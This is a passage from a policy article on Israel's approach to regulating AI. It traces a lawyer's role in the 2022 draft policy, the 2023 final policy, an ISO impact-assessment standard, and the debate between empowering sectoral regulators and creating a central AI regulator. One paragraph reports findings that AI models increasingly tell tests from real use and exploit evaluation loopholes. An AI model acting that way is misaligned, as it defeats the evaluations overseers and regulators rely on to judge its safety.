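The institute wanted Israel to adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU's proposed AI regulation, including those on social scoring by public authorities and real-time biometric identification by law enforcement. It would have allowed exceptions only for national security, and accepted that some bans could be temporary. It feared that without the bans Israel could become a "backyard" for testing technology that other countries prohibited. It cited a 2022 study that associated European and Californian data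 protection laws with a shift of clinical trials to countries with weaker protection. The warning is reasonable, but clinical trials are not closely comparable to most software.

The institute also objected that the draft covered only the private sector, although public authorities could use AI in welfare, taxation and policing. It wanted the Ministry of Justice to lead, because the innovation ministry's purpose was to promote industry.

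It also criticized the drafters for treating AI as a separate "bubble" and for not learning from Israel's failures to regulate privacy and cyber security, the two fields where Ashkenazi had spent most of his career.

The institute proposed combining the two models. A horizontal law would establish people's rights and the prohibitions, and sectoral rules would address each industry's particular problems. Soft tools would fill the gap while the government prepared the law.

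### The final policy of December 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the draft came out, and interest in regulating AI grew quickly. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology announced its final policy on 17 December 2023, the date also given in DataGuidance's *Israel*. The ministry's English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dates the draft to 17 November 2022, but the draft itself is dated 30 October.

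The ministry kept the sectoral approach, the preference for soft tools and the six principles, but it moved some way towards the institute's position on legislation. The draft had said that the policy might change as the field developed. The final version recommends periodically assessing whether a horizontal law is needed, including for problems that several sectors share. It sets no timetable, so the government could comply by reviewing the question occasionally and deciding to wait.

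The innovation ministry also kept the lead but would have to share more of the work. The draft had proposed a knowledge and coordination centre inside the ministry, with help from the Ministry of Justice. The final policy made this an AI Policy Coordination Center, an inter-agency body that would advise regulators, reduce overlaps between their rules and represent Israel in international discussions. A senior innovation ministry official would chair its steering committee. The other members would come from the justice and finance ministries, the Privacy Protection Authority and three other public bodies. The INCD is not among them, which is surprising given how much of the policy concerns the security of AI systems.

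The centre partly addresses the institute's concern about contradictory sectoral rules. But its listed functions are to advise and coordinate, and they do not include overruling a regulator.

The institute got less on its other demands. The government was developing a separate policy for the public sector, and the English summary contains no list of prohibited uses. In the summary, the government does promise future work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build many products.

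The transparency principle became more specific. People should know when they are interacting with AI and when someone is using it to make a recommendation or decision about them, and they should get an explanation they can understand. This applies only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The ministry also added intellectual property to the considerations that can limit an explanation. In the loan example, the bank could tell the woman that a model had scored her but withhold much of how it worked, on the ground that the details were commercially valuable.

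The policy depended heavily on a new centre. Soon after the announcement, the Israel Tech Policy Institute reported that the centre's staffing was at an early stage and that the government had not yet allocated the necessary money. The minister intended the cabinet to approve a resolution adopting the recommendations, but it had not yet done so. The institute linked the choice of soft tools to the government's difficulty in passing technology laws quickly, and thought the approach should not be kept in the long term.

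Gedalyahu later managed AI regulation at the ministry, according to the minutes of a May 2024 Knesset session. Ashkenazi's biography credits him only with the draft, although his consultancy continued into the year of the final policy.

### The ISO standard on impact assessment

Cyber Week's biography also lists Ashkenazi as a member of a working group developing an international standard for AI impact assessments. The group, WG1, is part of SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Yoav Evenstein has led Israel's delegation to the committee since 2018, according to the OECD's *Yoav Evenstein*.

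In an AI impact assessment, an organisation works out how a system could affect individuals, groups or society, and records what it finds. It considers foreseeable uses as well as the intended one. In an ordinary credit review, a bank estimates how many borrowers will fail to repay. In an impact assessment, it would also examine which applicants its model wrongly turns down, whether they tend to live in the same districts, and what happens to people who cannot get a loan.

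ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), *AI system impact assessment*, is the standard on this subject. Its catalogue record lists SC 42 but not the working group, so the standard is linked to Ashkenazi's biography by its subject. His individual contribution is unknown.

The standard, which ISO/IEC published on 28 May 2025, covers how to carry out and document an assessment, at what stages of a system's life to do so, and how to fit the assessment into an organisation's existing risk management. ISO/IEC intends it for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the bank and the company that sold it the model could follow it. It offers guidance and creates no legal duty, although a regulator could require companies to follow it.

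## University work and the question of who should regulate AI

Ashkenazi was already teaching while he worked for the government. According to his OECD biography from his years at the INCD, he taught a graduate course on law and technology at the University of Haifa's Center for Law and Technology. He also taught in Tel Aviv University's international programme on cyber politics and government.

According to the later biography from Tel Aviv University, he is an adjunct lecturer who teaches cyber law and policy there, at Haifa and at Reichman University. The biography gives no dates for this teaching. After two decades working for the government, he now also advises public and private organisations on complying with the rules on cybersecurity, AI and data protection, and on using cloud services and buying computer systems.

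### The Haifa centres and the Shamgar Center

The University of Haifa has two research centres close to his field, the Haifa Center for Law & Technology and the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy. The first holds conferences on subjects such as intellectual property, competition law and the use of language models as judges. Niva Elkin-Koren, a law professor, was the founding director of both centres and dean of the Haifa law faculty before she moved to Tel Aviv, according to Cyber Week's *Prof. Niva Elkin-Koren*.

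Elkin-Koren now heads the Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation in Tel Aviv University's law faculty. It opened in October 2022 to study how digital technology affects law and society, and it tries to get academics, companies and government talking to each other. A lawyer who has just left government is an obvious person for such a center to involve, but Ashkenazi has no formal title there.

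His professional circle and Elkin-Koren's had overlapped for years. An older list of speakers from the University of Haifa includes both of them, with Ashkenazi listed as legal adviser to the INCD, but their first documented joint work dates from 2026.

Ashkenazi returned to Haifa for a conference on 17 December 2025. The programme, the University of Haifa's *Financial Regulation and Technology in an Era of Uncertainty* (2025), lists him as a panellist from the Shamgar Center in a forty-minute session on privacy, data and AI in finance. Eldar Haber of Haifa moderated the panel, which also included Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman of Haifa and Hofit Wasserman Rozen, a doctoral candidate at Tel Aviv who had written about the right to an explanation from AI systems. The programme does not record what any of them said.

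### Signed writing

Ashkenazi has apparently published no academic book or journal article, and most of the texts he worked on are government documents, such as the 2022 draft AI policy.

The exception is a paper of 22 June 2026 that he signed with Elkin-Koren and her colleague at Tel Aviv, Issachar Rosen-Zvi. Its Hebrew title translates as "Artificial intelligence, election propaganda and the duty to label: before the Central Elections Committee". The title suggests a submission to the committee, which supervises Israel's parliamentary elections, on whether campaigns must label material made with AI. The Shamgar Center lists the paper without a summary, so its argument is unclear.

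His two co-authors also run a research forum on elections, digital platforms and AI. They set it up ahead of the 2026 elections to study problems such as information manipulation, attempts to keep minorities from voting, and voter registry privacy, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Elections, Digital Platforms, and Artificial Intelligence*.

On 26 July, about five weeks after the paper's date, the committee published rules on disclosing deepfakes in campaign material. In *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, Ravia and Hammer (2026) trace the rules to a recent amendment to the 1959 election propaganda law. There is no sign that the paper influenced the rules.

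### The International AI Safety Report

Ashkenazi's best-documented view on who should regulate AI comes from his comment on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments requested the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

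In *The 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a statement dated 4 February 2026, the Shamgar Center thanked Ashkenazi for his contribution on its behalf. It singled out his emphasis on the need to empower "traditional" regulatory institutions, as well as dedicated AI regulators, to use AI responsibly and reduce the risks particular to each sector.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do not name Ashkenazi among the report's contributors or in its acknowledgements. They list the Shamgar Center as a civil society reviewer, along with about thirty other organisations, including the Israel Democracy Institute, which had criticised the draft Israeli policy. These reviewers commented on a consolidated draft of the report, and the writers decided what to use. Ashkenazi therefore most likely commented on that draft, but he was not one of its authors.

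The report does not make specific policy recommendations, so it could not have adopted his. It was also an awkward place to raise the point, because the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. These are the problems that financial supervisors and privacy authorities deal with.

### The case for existing regulators

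The centre's statement gives Ashkenazi's conclusion without his reasons, but a common argument for it is that existing regulators already know their fields. Suppose a clinic buys an AI system to check scans for cancer. A health ministry already knows how often doctors miss a tumour, how much harm a late diagnosis does and what clinics do when two readings disagree. An AI regulator would have to learn all this, and as much again about lending, insurance and road safety.

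Existing regulators can also start sooner, because they already have legal powers over the companies in their field. A new body usually needs a statute before it can compel anyone, and the INCD has gone more than a decade without a permanent statute. Ashkenazi had made a similar argument about cyber security in 2020.

The deepfake rules are a good example of how existing bodies can regulate AI. The Knesset amended an old law to deal with false videos of candidates, and the committee that already supervised election propaganda wrote the details, so the Knesset did not need to create an AI regulator.

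Ashkenazi spoke of empowering these regulators, which matters because leaving AI to them as they are would cost nothing and might achieve little. The health ministry would need engineers who could test the scanning system, and probably the power to demand information from its maker. Cyber security is an example of what happens when regulators lack such staff and powers. Shwartz Altshuler writes that the State Comptroller found organisations rarely checked their suppliers' security.

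Suppliers are a particular problem with AI because a clinic is unlikely to build its own model. The national cyber bill would address the equivalent problem in cybersecurity by making essential organisations impose strict standards on their suppliers, as Barnea Jaffa Lande explain. A health ministry could similarly forbid clinics to buy a diagnostic system without seeing proper test results. That would probably work with a small Israeli vendor, but less well if the vendor had built its product on a large foreign developer's general-purpose model, because the developer would have little reason to open its records for one clinic.

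Test results are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Few health ministries could detect this on their own. It makes sense for one expert body to examine the underlying model while the health ministry judges whether the finished product is safe for patients. Ashkenazi's reported view is compatible with this, because he also wanted to strengthen dedicated AI regulators.

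### A regulator of regulators

The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University put forward a more centralised plan. Elad Gil and Tal Mimran wrote it in response to the government's draft policy of October 2022, which Ashkenazi had helped to write, and not to his later comment.

Gil and Mimran agreed with the draft that Israel should not pass a broad AI law, which they thought would hold back local industry. But they described the draft's common approach as a menu from which each regulator could choose what it liked. They expected some uses of AI to have two conflicting sets of rules and others to fall into "black holes" with none. Regulators seemed especially likely to miss general-purpose systems, since each would look only at its own sector. Courts and ministries might also interpret ordinary law, such as negligence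 law, differently from one field to the next.

They proposed a national "regulator of regulators" that would set binding policy for uses of AI that cut across sectors and issue guidelines to the sectoral regulators on interpreting existing law. Anyone who felt harmed by a sectoral regulator's decision on regulatory policy could ask the national regulator to re-examine it, and the result would be binding. The coordination centre proposed in the draft policy had no such powers, and Gil and Mimran doubted that a body which could only advise would achieve much uniformity.

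They also wanted all regulators to use the same method, and recommended one that the legal scholars Crootof and Ard had published in 2021. A regulator first works out what kind of legal uncertainty a technology creates. For the scanning system, the regulator would ask whether the rules on medical equipment apply. If they do, it would ask whether applying them still serves their purpose, and whether the health ministry or the privacy authority has the skill and legal power to act on the answer. The regulator then decides whether to allow or restrict the system in the meantime. Finally, it settles the matter by extending the existing law, writing new rules or creating a new regulatory regime.

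The third of those first questions is close to Ashkenazi's concern, since somebody needs to empower a ministry that lacks the skill or power to act. Both plans would also keep the sectoral regulators. The main difference is that Gil and Mimran specify who makes the final decision when a sectoral regulator and the central body disagree, a point the centre's short account of Ashkenazi's view does not cover.

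A drawback of their answer is that the body with less medical knowledge could make the final decision on a medical question. Suppose the health ministry rejects the scanning system because it misses too many tumours in young women, and the vendor complains to the national regulator that the ministry is being stricter than AI policy requires. Whether the error rate is acceptable is a medical question, but the vendor can easily present it as a question of regulatory policy for the national regulator to decide. The regulator could avoid this by deferring to the ministry on medical matters, but it would then give up some of the uniformity it was created to provide.

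The model Gil and Mimran chose also has a weakness. They pointed to the 2018 cyber law memorandum, which would have given the INCD a similar role in guiding other regulators, though they acknowledged that AI and cyber defence differ in important ways. The memorandum never became law, and some of the ministries the INCD relied on instead had no working cyber unit. A regulator that works through other regulators can do little with a ministry that has nobody to carry out its instructions, which is perhaps the best argument for Ashkenazi's emphasis.

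Gil and Mimran have the better argument where no traditional regulator exists. Their example was social media, where American law gave platforms broad immunity for what users posted. The platforms developed automated filters that shaped what billions of people could say and read. By the time Texas and the European Union passed laws to regulate them, the companies were powerful and their practices hard to change. Gil and Mimran therefore wanted Israel to consider binding rules early for AI that directly affects fundamental rights. Strengthening the banking supervisor or the health ministry would not have solved the problems with social media.

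Some of the disagreement could be settled by deciding which questions need the same answer from every regulator. One is what counts as AI, since Israel has no binding legal definition. In a report on defining AI for regulation, the researcher Amit Haim recommends a broad definition, close to the OECD's, that sectoral regulators could adjust within limits. Without a shared definition, a company's program might count as AI for its financial regulator but not for the health ministry.

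### The National AI Directorate

In 2025 the government created a different kind of central body, the National AI Directorate. The Prime Minister's Office announced that its first head would be Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit. The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate's tasks include writing a national plan to accelerate AI, building computing infrastructure, promoting international cooperation and giving ministries "professional guidance and consultation" on regulation.

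As announced, this fits Ashkenazi's view better than Gil and Mimran's, because the ministries keep their powers and a dedicated body advises them. The announcement included nothing like the binding authority that Gil and Mimran wanted, nor any promise of more staff or stronger powers for the existing regulators.

Another problem is that the directorate is responsible for making Israel "a global AI superpower", as the Prime Minister's Office put it, and will also advise on how strictly to regulate AI. The Israel Democracy Institute had objected to the innovation ministry's lead on AI policy for a similar reason. A directorate that wants hospitals to adopt AI quickly may give the health ministry useful technical help, but it is not a neutral adviser on when to refuse a product.

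It is also unclear how the directorate fits in with older bodies. The Jerusalem Post noted that the INCD's powers were still ambiguous in law, which left room for conflict with the directorate, and recalled the INCD's long dispute with the Shin Bet over cyber defence. An INCD spokeswoman said the two directorates would work closely together. The innovation ministry was also still involved in AI policy. Its director of AI policy and regulation, Yosef Gedalyahu, who had helped coordinate the 2022 draft, appeared on the regulators' panel at the Haifa conference in December 2025, where Ashkenazi was also a panellist.
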